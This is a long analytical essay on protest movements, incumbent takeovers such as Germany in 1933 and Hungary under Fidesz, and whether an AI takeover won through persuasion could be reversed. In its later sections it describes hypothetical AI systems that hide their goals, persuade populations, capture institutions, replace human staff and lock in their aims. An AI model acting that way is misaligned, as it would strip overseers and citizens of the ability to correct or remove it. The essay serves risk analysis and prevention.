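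A peaceful movement needs many kinds of people, so no single group can easily take all the power once the movement wins. Competitive elections are then a reasonable compromise between allies who don't trust one another. Organisers also get used to bargaining and sharing decisions, and Bayer and colleagues think these habits carry over into the new government. Citizens learn that they can defend the rules by protesting, as people in Benin did twice. An armed movement concentrates power in a chain of command, and it leaves behind veterans with weapons and families with deaths to avenge.

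People who served the old ruler can change sides more safely if the opposition isn't killing their colleagues. Stephan and Chenoweth found large-scale defections by security forces in 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. But when they adjusted for other factors, they could not show that nonviolence itself made defections more likely.

Some evidence suggests that nonviolent movements leave a more open society. Bethke and Jonathan Pinckney found that nonviolent transitions improved the quality of democracy mainly through greater freedom of expression and association. People need these freedoms to notice that a new government is abusing its power and to organise against it.

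### Would these campaigns have won anyway?

People may choose peaceful protest where the ruler is already weak or reluctant to shoot. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, replies that most regimes do use force against mass protest, and that nonviolent campaigns still do better after adjustment for repression, military capacity and regime type. Chenoweth adds that observers tend to call a ruler weak only after protesters have won. Few people called Sudan's Omar al-Bashir weak before 2019.

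This is a good reply to the claim that nonviolent campaigns face only soft opponents, but a weaker one to the problem of missing failures, which Stephan and Chenoweth call the main limitation of their study. Movements that the police crush in their first week often go unrecorded. If another 100 nonviolent campaigns failed too early to be recorded for every 100 in the data, their true success rate would be about 27%, almost the same as for violent campaigns. Armed groups can also fail early, though, and a list that requires 1,000 battle deaths leaves those out too. Nobody knows which kind of campaign has more missing failures.

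Many of the "nonviolent" campaigns also involved stone-throwing, arson or fights with the police. *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (Kadivar and Ketchley, 2018) found that riots were associated with political liberalisation across 103 non-democratic countries. During Egypt's 2011 uprising, crowds weakened the police by attacking their stations. Chenoweth accepts that about 40% of nonviolent campaigns had a violent fringe but argues that the violence usually hurts the campaign, because it gives the government an excuse for repression and frightens away supporters.

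*Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Christoph Dworschak showing that reclassifying even a few campaigns can change the conclusions about which method works better. Experts disagree, for example, about Iran's 1979 revolution, which Bartkowski describes as nonviolent and Levitsky and Way count as violent.

### Fewer victories since 2010

Chenoweth later extended the data to 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019. Among those that had ended, 51% of nonviolent and 26% of violent campaigns succeeded, close to the original figures. But the nonviolent success rate fell from a peak of 65% in the 1990s to below 34% since 2010. The rate for violent campaigns since 2010 was even lower, at 8%.

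The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard's Ash Center, gives a bleaker figure. It reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. The gap probably comes from different definitions of success, since a movement can bring down a ruler without getting a democracy.

In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the recent decline in nonviolent campaigns' success rate mainly to changes in the movements. Average participation at the peak of a campaign had dropped from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Organisers relied more on street marches, which disrupt an economy less than strikes do, and on social media, which the police can monitor. More than half of the campaigns since 2010 had violent fringes, up from about a third in earlier decades.

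Dahl and colleagues tested several such explanations, using separate data on movements that demanded democracy between 1900 and 2019, and most fitted the data poorly. Movements shrank in the years when they succeeded most, and they grew again after 2010. This measure is the number of participants, whereas Chenoweth's is a share of the population, so the two can move differently. Changes in the movements' diversity and leadership did not match the rise and fall in success either, and neither did changes in physical repression. In the autocracies where people were protesting, repression was lower on average in the 2010s than in the 1990s.

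Their main result is that mass protest made a transition to democracy more likely only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, with no detectable effect before or after. For most of the twentieth century, protest helped to bring down leaders, but another autocrat usually took over. Since about 2010, it has not had a clear effect even on whether leaders fall. A few unusual cases probably don't explain this pattern. More than 20 transitions from the successful period would have to become failures before its peak noticeably flattened, and about ten later failures would have to become successes to weaken the recent decline substantially.

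Dahl and colleagues suspect that the international situation matters more than the movements do. As fear of communism faded, the United States had less reason to protect friendly dictators, and officials who expected their ruler to lose foreign support had a reason to present themselves as reformers. Later, Western governments worried more about terrorism and instability, and China offered autocrats another source of money and diplomatic help. The team considers this account plausible but says it still needs testing.

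Chenoweth now also puts more weight on what governments do. Some of the Serbian police who ignored an order to fire on crowds in 2000 said they did so because they thought they had seen a friend or cousin among the protesters. Chenoweth told Harvard Magazine that autocrats have since trained their forces to resist sympathy for protesters, purged officers of doubtful loyalty or brought in outsiders, such as the Saudi troops who went to Bahrain.

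The decline also weakens the evidence on durability. The democracies that Bayer and colleagues studied began before 2007, many of them in the favourable period, and foreign support that helped create a democracy may also have helped it survive. In Sudan, a more recent case, al-Bashir fell in 2019 after months of protest, but the army took back full control in 2021.

### Lasting consent and removable rulers

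These campaigns are only partly examples of power won by persuasion. Organisers had to persuade neighbours, workers and soldiers, who could refuse and who also heard the government's side. But they put pressure on the ruler as well. Stephan and Chenoweth write that nonviolent resistance achieves its demands "against the will of the opponent", through strikes and other refusals to cooperate. A dictator who resigns because a strike has stopped the railways may not have been persuaded.

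Most of what lasted in the successful cases was a set of rules for removing rulers. By 2016 Benin had held six presidential elections and handed over power four times. The country would have looked unstable if judged by how long each president stayed, but people kept supporting the system partly because they could use it to remove a president they disliked. Despite that support, in 2019, under a president who had won office fairly, the authorities kept every opposition party out of the parliamentary election.

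Iran's revolutionary government reached its 47th year in 2026, matching the median lifespan of democracies that followed nonviolent campaigns. Both began with mass support, but only the democracies had to keep seeking it in elections. A long period in power is therefore poor evidence of continuing consent unless people could have ended it. If the AI adviser in the persuaded country were still popular after thirty years, its popularity would matter less than whether it had ever lost a vote and given up the power in question.

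The adviser would also lack most of what seems to make peaceful victories last. It could win people over one at a time, in private, so its supporters would never need to form unions, bargain with allies or learn how to protest. They might approve of it as much as Benin's marchers approved of their constitution, but have no more practice at restraining it than Guinea-Bissau's citizens had at restraining their army.

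None of these studies tests what happens when a movement hides its aims from its own supporters, but Iran is one discouraging example. In 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini told foreign journalists that the clergy would not govern. Many secular Iranians marched for him, and by the time they objected to clerical rule, his allies controlled the courts and had their own armed force.

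## What changes when popular support becomes control of institutions?

Khomeini's allies used a period of mass support to gain control that no longer depended on it. Elected leaders can do something similar without a revolution. Opponents who later win back public opinion may still have no way to remove those in power.

### From votes to control

A politician can gain office by winning votes, and an unelected adviser can gain it by winning trust. A person in office can usually appoint officials and judges, propose laws, influence public broadcasters and direct the police. These powers then protect whoever holds them. Loyal judges can dismiss legal challenges, and a loyal parliament can change the election rules. Broadcasters can keep bad news from voters, and the police can make protest more dangerous. These protections can remain even if the leader later becomes unpopular.

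Each step also lasts longer than the one before. In the chatbot experiment with the longest follow-up, changed opinions had a half-life of about three and a half months. Parliaments commonly sit for four or five years. Hungary's constitutional judges serve twelve years, and a constitution may stay in force until two-thirds of parliament agrees to change it. The AI adviser's judges, with their ten-year terms, could outlast the support that let it appoint them.

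Political scientists call it an incumbent takeover when an elected leader removes the checks on their own power. In *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Svolik (2014) looked separately at military coups and incumbent takeovers to see whether the risk of each drops sharply at some point in a new democracy's life and stays low. He found such a drop for coups but not for incumbent takeovers. One possible reason is that officers who have obeyed civilians for years come to expect one another to keep obeying, whereas every election gives someone the powers needed for an incumbent takeover.

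### Germany, January 1933 to August 1934

The Nazis never won a majority in a free election. Their share of the vote fell from 37% in July 1932 to 33% that November, but they were still the largest party in parliament. Conservative politicians believed they could use Hitler's following while controlling him, and on their advice President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Only two other Nazis joined the cabinet, but one of them, Hermann Göring, took charge of the police in Prussia, where about three in five Germans lived.

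In February, Göring enrolled some 50,000 men from Nazi and allied paramilitary groups as auxiliary police. An arsonist set fire to the parliament building on 27 February, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press and allowed detention without trial. Police and the Nazi Party's paramilitary stormtroopers arrested tens of thousands of people, many of them communists. They tortured many prisoners and killed hundreds that year. Even in these conditions, the Nazis won only 44% of the vote on 5 March and needed a nationalist party's seats for a majority.

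On 23 March, parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws without its consent, including laws that departed from the constitution. The measure needed a two-thirds majority. The communist deputies were in custody, in hiding or abroad, and stormtroopers surrounded the building. The Catholic Centre Party voted in favour after Hitler promised to respect the church's rights. Only the Social Democrats voted against.

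The new powers made the next steps much easier. In April the government began dismissing Jews and political opponents from the civil service. Stormtroopers occupied trade union offices in May, and in July a law made the Nazi Party the only legal party. The army remained independent, and its generals saw the stormtroopers as rivals. Between 30 June and 2 July 1934, Hitler had at least 85 people murdered, including the stormtroopers' leader, Ernst Röhm, and a former chancellor. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler took over the president's powers, and soldiers swore to obey him personally.

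All this took 18 months. The Nazis had persuaded about a third of voters, which was enough to make a bargain with people who already held power, and they gained much of the rest of their control through violence. About 90% of voters approved Hitler's new position in a plebiscite that August. Nobody can know how many of them meant it, but even a large fall in his real support would no longer have removed him, and he stayed in power until foreign armies defeated him eleven years later.

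### How often do countries recover?

Most elected leaders who dismantle a democracy move more slowly than Hitler did and keep holding elections, so voters sometimes get a chance to stop them. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tracks such cases using experts' ratings of each country. It calls a substantial and sustained fall in democratic quality an episode of autocratization. If a recovery follows closely and is a reaction to the fall, it calls the two together a U-turn.

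Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, found 98 U-turns between 1900 and 2022. Their updated count, through 2023, is 102 U-turns in 198 episodes of autocratization. V-Dem researchers have also published several percentages that look inconsistent because they are shares of different totals.

| Share that ended in a U-turn | Out of | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | All episodes of autocratization | 1900–2023 |
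| 46% | Episodes that began in democracies | 1900–2023 |
| 42% | Episodes that began in democracies | 1994–2023 |
| 54% | Democracies that broke down | 1994–2023 |

The 52% includes countries that were not democracies to begin with. A dictatorship that becomes harsher and then returns to its usual level of repression counts as a U-turn, although nobody there has regained the power to remove the government. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, looked at 68 cases in which a country returned to roughly its earlier level of democracy. In 36 of them, the country was not a democracy at the start or at the end.

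The 42% and the 54% refer to the same recoveries. Roughly four in five democracies broke down once autocratization had begun, meaning that they stopped meeting the minimum standard for a democracy. The 54% is a share of those breakdowns, while the 42% is a share of all episodes, including those in which democracy survived. Every figure is less certain because some episodes were unfinished, including 15 in 2023 in which democracy had not yet broken down.

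Democracies that recovered usually did so early, reversing their decline after about five years on average. As of January 2025, V-Dem researchers knew of no democracy, except possibly Bolivia, that had broken down and then returned to its previous level after more than ten years of autocratization. They concluded that reversal becomes "close to impossible" after a decade. But this pattern may partly reflect selection, since unpopular or clumsy leaders tend to lose power early.

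### Recoveries that did not last

Bianchi and colleagues followed countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back. They called a recovery enduring if the country's score on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. Most recoveries before 1994 passed this test, but nearly 90% of those since then failed it. The only two that passed, Mali and Malawi, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

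The figure of nearly 90% is based on very few countries. Of the 21 recoveries after 1994, five finished in 2022, when the data end, so it was too early to tell whether they would last. Of the other 16, two endured and 14 (88%) did not. The test is also strict, since a country whose score slips from 0.80 to 0.74 fails it but is still a democracy. If 54% of broken democracies recover and one recovery in eight lasts, about 7% of breakdowns lead to a lasting recovery. This estimate is rough because the two groups of cases differ slightly.

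Bianchi and colleagues think leftover appointees are one reason recoveries fail. In Sri Lanka, President Mahinda Rajapaksa weakened the courts and repressed journalists and opponents over ten years, then lost the 2015 election to Maithripala Sirisena, who promised to undo this. Many institutions were still full of Rajapaksa's supporters, who could obstruct reform from within. Another reason is the winners' own ambitions, since new leaders inherit the powers their predecessors accumulated and have little incentive to give them up. In 2018 Sirisena dismissed his prime minister and tried to put Rajapaksa in the job.

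If reformers follow the rules, the old regime's appointees can block them for years. Breaking the rules is faster, but it weakens respect for law and gives the next leader a precedent for doing the same.

### How Fidesz kept power in Hungary for 16 years

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote in Hungary in 2010. Under the electoral system, this gave it 68% of the seats, enough to change the constitution without any other party's votes. Fidesz passed a new constitution the following year. It also lowered the retirement age for judges to 62, which forced out many senior judges before the EU's highest court ruled the change unlawful. Parliament appointed the chief prosecutor and the media regulator to nine-year terms.

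A new election law favoured the largest party even more. In 2014 Fidesz's share of the vote fell to 45%, but the party kept two-thirds of the seats. In 2018 owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 news outlets to a single pro-government foundation. In 2022 the European Parliament declared that Hungary had become an electoral autocracy, a country that holds elections without meeting the other basic standards of democracy.

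Fidesz still lost on 12 April 2026. With almost all the votes counted, Tisza, a new party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, had 53% to Fidesz's 38%, according to *Elections in Hungary*, an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW. Turnout reached a record of nearly 80%, and Orbán congratulated Magyar after the preliminary results. *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) names corruption, which independent journalists had kept exposing, as a primary reason for Fidesz's loss of support.

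The electoral system that had protected Fidesz now magnified its defeat. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, notes that Tisza won 70% of the seats with a final 54% of the vote, much as Fidesz had won 68% with 54% in 2022. With only 55% of the seats, Tisza could have formed a government but not changed the constitution, and many of Orbán's appointees would have kept their jobs. That is roughly what happened in Poland after 2023. Donald Tusk's coalition defeated the Law and Justice party but, as Bianchi and colleagues describe, a president and a constitutional court loyal to that party obstructed the coalition's reforms. In 2025 Polish voters elected another president backed by Law and Justice.

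### What the new government reversed

Magyar took office in May. His government quickly closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had created to pressure independent organisations, and suspended the news service of public television and radio. It also set up an office to recover stolen public assets. Carothers expects the recovery to be slow, partly because Fidesz had made much of the corruption legal.

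In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting years already served. In practice this bars Orbán from returning to the job, as OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) explains. In July, parliament passed another constitutional amendment by 139 votes to 6, according to New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026), while Fidesz and its ally boycotted the vote. The amendment limited members of parliament to 12 years and made constitutional judges retire at 70. It also ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024 and who had refused to resign. ABC News' *Hungary’s president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026) reports that Sulyok signed the amendment on the last day allowed.

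In late November the government was still preparing a new constitution, and Tageblatt's *Ungarn ein halbes Jahr nach den Wahlen* (2026) describes the government's reforms of the courts and the media as under way. Fidesz had kept its local branches, a loyal core of voters and some influence in business and the media.

Hungary's decline had lasted well over ten years, so a full recovery would contradict the claim that reversal is nearly impossible after a decade. It is too early to tell whether Hungary will recover fully, and Bianchi and colleagues' test could not produce a result before 2031.

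### The dispute over methods

Some critics of Fidesz also objected to how Magyar's government was undoing its work. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) said that plans to remove the president and the head of the constitutional court lacked due process. The public had five days to comment on the July amendment. Parliament could already impeach a president through a process run by the constitutional court, but the government chose to change the constitution instead. Human Rights Watch compared the new retirement age, which ended the term of the court's 70-year-old president, with the one Fidesz had used against judges in 2011.

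Magyar defends this by saying that voters gave him a mandate and that Sulyok had failed to stand in the way of Orbán's antidemocratic measures. A court full of Orbán's appointees would also have been an odd choice to decide whether Orbán's president could stay. But a government that can end any official's term by amending the constitution can also remove officials who are doing their jobs well. Hanson (2026) reports in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* that the reforms have broad public support and that analysts warn of a backlash.

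Many Fidesz supporters deny that Hungary needed rescuing. Their party won four elections in a row, passed its laws through parliament and left office when it lost. In their view, the real abuse began in 2026. "Tyranny is no longer a threat, but a reality," Orbán wrote after Sulyok signed. Fidesz took its case to the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe. According to *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten* (Ancsy, 2026), the party argued that term limits for members of parliament restrict voters' choice, and that ending the terms of the president and five constitutional judges early threatens the independence of their institutions. It also argued that people have too few ways to appeal against the asset recovery office.

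Human Rights Watch has made some of the same complaints, so they cannot all be the resentment of people who lost. The Venice Commission planned to adopt its opinion on 11–12 December, almost half a year after Sulyok asked for it (Sereg, 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*).

Fidesz supporters are also right that elections remained competitive. Orbán's opponents faced hostile public media and rules that his party had written, but they could form a party, campaign, and have their votes counted, and no armed force kept the loser in office. Germans had lost these protections by mid-1933. Orbán had turned popular support into control of many institutions, but he still had to win elections, so a change in public opinion could remove him.

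Magyar's government now faces the same test. If it wrote election rules under which it could hardly lose, Hungary would have replaced one entrenched party with another. Reversing Orbán's rule in a way that respects voters means accepting that fair rules might eventually let Fidesz win.

### When a ruler no longer needs people

Hitler needed policemen and soldiers who would obey him, and Orbán needed officials, judges and editors. These people can refuse to cooperate, leak documents or join the other side, and ordinary workers can strike. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that leaders' dependence on other people has spread power throughout society, and that AI could end that dependence.

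The argument is that a head of government could fill the civil service with AI systems that follow the leader's instructions, perhaps to save money. Even before that, cheap AI workers would let a government use legal powers it now lacks the staff to enforce, for example by prosecuting every minor offence its opponents commit. If robots later replaced soldiers, there would be no soldiers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Workers could still strike, but machines could do their jobs. The leader could eventually replace even the allies who helped with the takeover.

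One of Forethought's scenarios combines persuasion with force and sabotage. A head of state gains sole control of the most advanced AI, whose superhuman skill in persuasion helps the ruling party win elections by landslides. The leader then uses AI to watch the population and prosecute opponents. Next, the leader orders a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power, uses the attack to justify emergency powers, and dissolves parliament. Nobody knows how likely this is, but most of the steps have precedents, including the emergency decree after the 1933 Reichstag fire in Berlin.

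Even partial automation might make it easier for a leader to dissolve parliament. Suppose the leader needs ten commanders to obey, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%, even though the two remaining commanders are each as likely to refuse as before.

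In the persuaded country, the AI adviser would need popular support only until it had used that support to gain control of institutions. Until then, it would have to keep persuading people, as in the simple model of monthly conversations. Once machines under its control ran the police and the power stations, people could change their minds without affecting its position. Evidence that changed opinions fade within months would then be of little help in predicting how long the adviser could rule.

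Forethought is mainly concerned with human leaders, but the same dependence on cooperation limits an AI system with its own aims. Forethought notes that if a leader stages a coup with the help of an AI system that is hiding its real goals, the leader might hold power only until the system seizes it.

### Objections to the argument

AI systems might refuse too. Forethought does not expect them to obey leaders without question by default, and it recommends training them to follow the law and reject orders that would help a coup. In the example of the ten commanders, eight AI systems that reliably refused illegal orders would stop the attempt every time, which is better protection than human commanders offered. But copies of one model are likely to obey or refuse together, so a single flaw or hidden loyalty could lead all eight to obey. Forethought therefore recommends that armed forces buy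 AI systems from several independent suppliers. Some cases would still be hard, such as a constitutional crisis in which a president and a court disagree about what the law requires.

Replacing people would take time, and some of them would notice. In Forethought's example of a president who fills the government with loyal AI, officials resign and the press protests. Parliament, the courts and rival companies could intervene while they still had the power. Forethought worries that a war or another emergency could lead governments to deploy these systems before anyone had checked them properly.

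The last people not yet replaced by machines might also gain power. If AI ran everything except the repair of power lines, a few thousand line workers could stop the economy by staying home. Forethought assumes robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers, but accepts that building them would take significant technical progress. A leader who moved against opponents before then would still depend on anyone whose job machines could not do.

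Loyal machines would help any ruler, including one who had taken power by force. With robots in place of its engineers and soldiers, the saboteur in the blacked-out country could ignore public hatred, as the adviser could ignore disappointment. It would also have no officers who might stage a coup, though somebody might still hack the machines.

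## Would an AI takeover led by persuasion be recoverable?

An AI ruler whose machines had replaced police officers and engineers might never have to give up power, even if it had gained that power without killing anyone. Philosophers who study the worst possible futures rank a permanent loss of human control alongside human extinction. Researchers disagree about how likely a takeover by persuasion is to be permanent, and the answer affects how to divide effort between preventing such takeovers and preventing violent ones.

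### Catastrophe without deaths

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently destroy most of its potential for a good future. An existential catastrophe, in which such a risk comes true, need not kill anyone. For example, humanity might develop extremely powerful technology but use it in a way that achieves only a small part of what was possible and that nobody can feasibly correct later. Bostrom had already classed life imprisonment with death in *Existential Risks* (2002), because both radically reduce a person's chance of living as they hoped to.

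The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes three ways humanity could lose its potential: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form. Ord distinguishes dystopias that some people force on the rest from dystopias that most people want. If the two imaginary takeovers spread across the world and became permanent, the saboteur's would be a forced dystopia, while the AI adviser's might be one that most people want.

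Neither country would qualify on its own, because the rest of the world would keep its potential. Whether a wanted dystopia is terrible also depends on one's values. Someone who cares only about happiness might see little wrong with a contented world run by an AI, but someone who values self-government would consider it a disaster.

Philosophers who agree on values may still disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether to judge an event by what people could expect when it happened or by how it turned out. Suppose a worldwide takeover has a 90% chance of being permanent, but rebels end it after sixty years. It would count as an existential catastrophe if judged by expectations, but not if judged by the outcome. People deciding how to prepare can't know how a takeover will turn out, so they need to estimate the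 chance that it would be permanent.

### Extremely costly or impossible?

Gruetzemacher sorts loss-of-control incidents by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. In the first case, governments need a plan to contain the AI, neutralise it and recover. Such a plan cannot help if regaining control is impossible, so only work done beforehand is useful. That loss of control lasts indefinitely, though it does not always involve extinction.

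The extremely costly cases are either adversarial or accidental, which roughly match active and passive loss of control. One kind of accident is "slow capture", in which people depend on AI for years until they lose the skills and institutions needed to manage without it.

In the adversarial case of the blacked-out country, people could regain control, but with extremely heavy losses, as long as they could still cut the saboteur off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power stations it needs. Regaining control would become impossible if the saboteur could defend and repair all of these without human help.

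The persuaded country would look like a case of slow capture even if the AI adviser had set out to gain power, and treating it as an accident could be a serious mistake. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, which are automatic interventions that, like a halt in share trading, allow a quick restart. The measures recommended for adversaries grow steadily harsher and stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. A government that mistook the adviser's campaign for an accident might suspend the adviser for a week, find no fault and switch it back on.

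Officials would also find it hard to justify harsh measures against the adviser. Gruetzemacher proposes that the damage done by containment should be roughly proportional to the damage done by the incident, and shutting down power supplies could harm billions of people. In the blacked-out country, the power is already off and people are dying, whereas officials in the persuaded country would have to impose a blackout on people who thought nothing was wrong. Gruetzemacher would allow a shutdown if humanity were about to lose control permanently, but the adviser's supporters would deny that this was happening. Recovery in the persuaded country could therefore go from "extremely costly" to "impossible" without anyone authorising the strongest response.

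A warning system based on visible harm might also miss a takeover led by persuasion. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) expect loss of control to emerge gradually and propose a scale from 0 to 5. Level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. A popular AI adviser might cause few recorded incidents before reaching level 5.

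Gruetzemacher's definition covers only AI systems outside anyone's control, so it leaves out a dictator who rules through obedient AI. But *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that people who controlled very advanced AI could use it to manipulate populations into willingly accepting them as leaders.

### Reasons to expect recovery

A takeover by persuasion doesn't kill the people who could reverse it or destroy the power stations and hospitals they would need. People can still argue back, and as long as the ruler relies on human officials and workers, any of them can refuse to cooperate.

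Persuasion is also an unreliable way to take over. Gruetzemacher draws on security research by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who want to close off technical routes to power so that even a superintelligent system would have to rely on methods such as persuasion. A system that has found a flaw in a power station's software can test its attack on a copy, but it can't run the same kind of test on an engineer it wants to recruit, who might refuse or call the police.

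However, survival alone does not keep skills usable. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch an AI off, yet be unable to do so because it has no replacement. They suggest independent fallback systems, retaining human experts and testing the handover in advance. For example, the persuaded country's engineers could run the grid without the adviser for one day every month to test whether they could do it for a year.

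### Reasons to doubt it

Reversing an AI takeover led by persuasion would depend on the people the AI had persuaded. Persuasion can change the standards by which people judge their situation, whereas after a blackout they keep the same standards and can see that they are worse off. Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie who grants humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed best at the time but was dismally flawed.

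The ruler might also need their approval only briefly. Hitler took 18 months to go from chancellor to unchallenged dictator. An AI adviser that could draft laws overnight and fill every vacant post with a copy of itself might need less time. In the longest chatbot experiment, changes in opinion had a half-life of about three and a half months. At that rate, more than half of a change would remain after three months even if the adviser stopped campaigning on its first day in office, which it would have no reason to do.

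Human dictators eventually die, which gives their subjects another chance. An AI ruler need not.

### Stable totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan has asked what would happen if a totalitarian government, one that tries to control every part of life, could avoid the problem of its leaders dying. In a summary on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived or softened after their founders died. Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao.

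Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be brief or whether the world was lucky. He argues that they can last only if successors share the founders' beliefs. But as long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may weaken their faith. The greatest dangers are therefore technology that solves the problem of succession, and world government, which would leave no freer countries to learn from. In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

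80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers the risk much lower, though its estimate is for a regime that lasts for ever, which is a stronger claim than Caplan's. A thousand years is already a great deal to ask. For an even chance of lasting that long, a regime would need a constant hazard rate of

1 − 0.5^(1/1000) ≈ 0.07% a year.

Revolutionary regimes, the most durable autocracies in the modern data, have collapsed at an average rate of about 1.1% a year over their first thirty years. At that rate, fewer than one in 50,000 would last a thousand years. For half of them to last that long, the yearly risk would have to fall by about 94%, to 0.07%. An immortal ruler would remove only some of the risk, because most changes of leader in autocracies do not end the regime. The ruler would also have to remove most of the danger from foreign enemies and disloyal followers.

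An AI ruler might also face Caplan's problem of succession. Developers now replace their best models within months. If the AI refused to upgrade itself, foreign systems would overtake it, but if it did upgrade, it would have to trust a successor whose aims might differ from its own.

### Lock-in

In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could make a ruler's aims last, because software can be copied exactly. An institution run by AI could store copies of its original systems in many places, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed. If a new situation arose, it could restart an original and ask it what to do.

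Suppose it keeps five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being corrupted each year, and at the end of each year it restores all five to the majority version. The aims are lost only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000, so the risk over a thousand years is about 1%. Finnveden and colleagues concluded that if most of the world's economic and military power backed such an institution, it could probably pursue its aims for millions of years.

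They showed that lock-in could be possible, not that it is likely. The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently and that the original was sound. If all five share a flaw, comparing them won't remove it. More importantly, the institution would need AI systems with stable aims that it could verify. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list evidence that current systems can gradually lose their alignment while in use. A misaligned AI that seized power would have to control its successors' aims better than its makers had controlled its own.

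It could avoid that task by never upgrading, but that would be safe only if nobody else were building better systems. Lock-in by this route therefore depends on having no serious rivals. If the persuaded country were surrounded by independent countries with their own AI systems, its adviser would be in a much weaker position than one that governed the world.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control without any AI seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human work. If AI can do that work better, companies that keep people in charge will lose to companies that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can then use their growing wealth to push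 laws and public opinion towards replacing more people.

Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of influence "effectively irreversible". One reason is that people and firms stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so the skill may start to disappear before AI can replace it. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which delegation similarly weakens human abilities until resistance becomes impossible. People might still prosper throughout, living on investments or government payments, and so see little reason to resist.

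In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *Gradual disempowerment*, critics doubted that everyone would lose power. If AI-run companies still paid their profits to human shareholders, they argued, those shareholders could spend the money as they liked, so it was more likely that a few people would hold most of the power. They also argued that if each AI faithfully served its user, anyone unhappy with events could ask their AI what to do. One reply was that people want contradictory things. An AI that respected a user's wish not to question their beliefs would be obeying that user, even if the user ended up miserable.

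The point about shareholders seems right, and it makes total disempowerment less likely, but it gives less reason to expect that everyone else could reverse a takeover. People without work or wealth would have little to bargain with, whether a thousand owners or a thousand AI systems held power. Still, owners die, quarrel and sometimes change sides, so their rule would probably be easier to end than that of an AI with fixed aims.

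### How reversibility affects priorities

A simple way to compare threats is to multiply the chance of a takeover by the chance that nobody ever reverses it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a takeover led by persuasion has a 10% chance of happening this century and a 30% chance of being permanent if it does. A takeover led by force has a 4% chance of happening and a 90% chance of being permanent. The chances of a permanent takeover are then

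10% × 30% = 3% for persuasion, and

4% × 90% = 3.6% for force.

Force ranks slightly higher even though it is much less likely. But this ranking depends heavily on the 30%, which is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate.

| Chance that a takeover by persuasion is permanent | Overall chance of a permanent takeover by persuasion | Compared with 3.6% for force |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Much lower |
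| 30% | 3% | Slightly lower |
| 36% | 3.6% | Equal |
| 50% | 5% | Higher |
| 70% | 7% | About double |

Reasonable people could defend any figure in the first column, so we can't use the calculation to decide which threat deserves more attention. It is more useful for choosing what to do about each one. Making takeovers by persuasion 10 percentage points less likely to be permanent would remove 1 point of permanent risk, compared with 0.4 for the same improvement against force. But each percentage point off the chance of a takeover would remove 0.9 points of permanent risk for force and only 0.3 for persuasion. With these numbers, it makes more sense to spend on fallback systems and fixed-term powers against persuasion and on security against force.

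The comparison so far gives no weight to takeovers that people eventually reverse. Let a permanent takeover count as 100 units of harm and a temporary one as *h*, whatever the method. Expected harm is then

0.10 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7*h*) = 3 + 0.07*h* for persuasion, and

0.04 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1*h*) = 3.6 + 0.004*h* for force.

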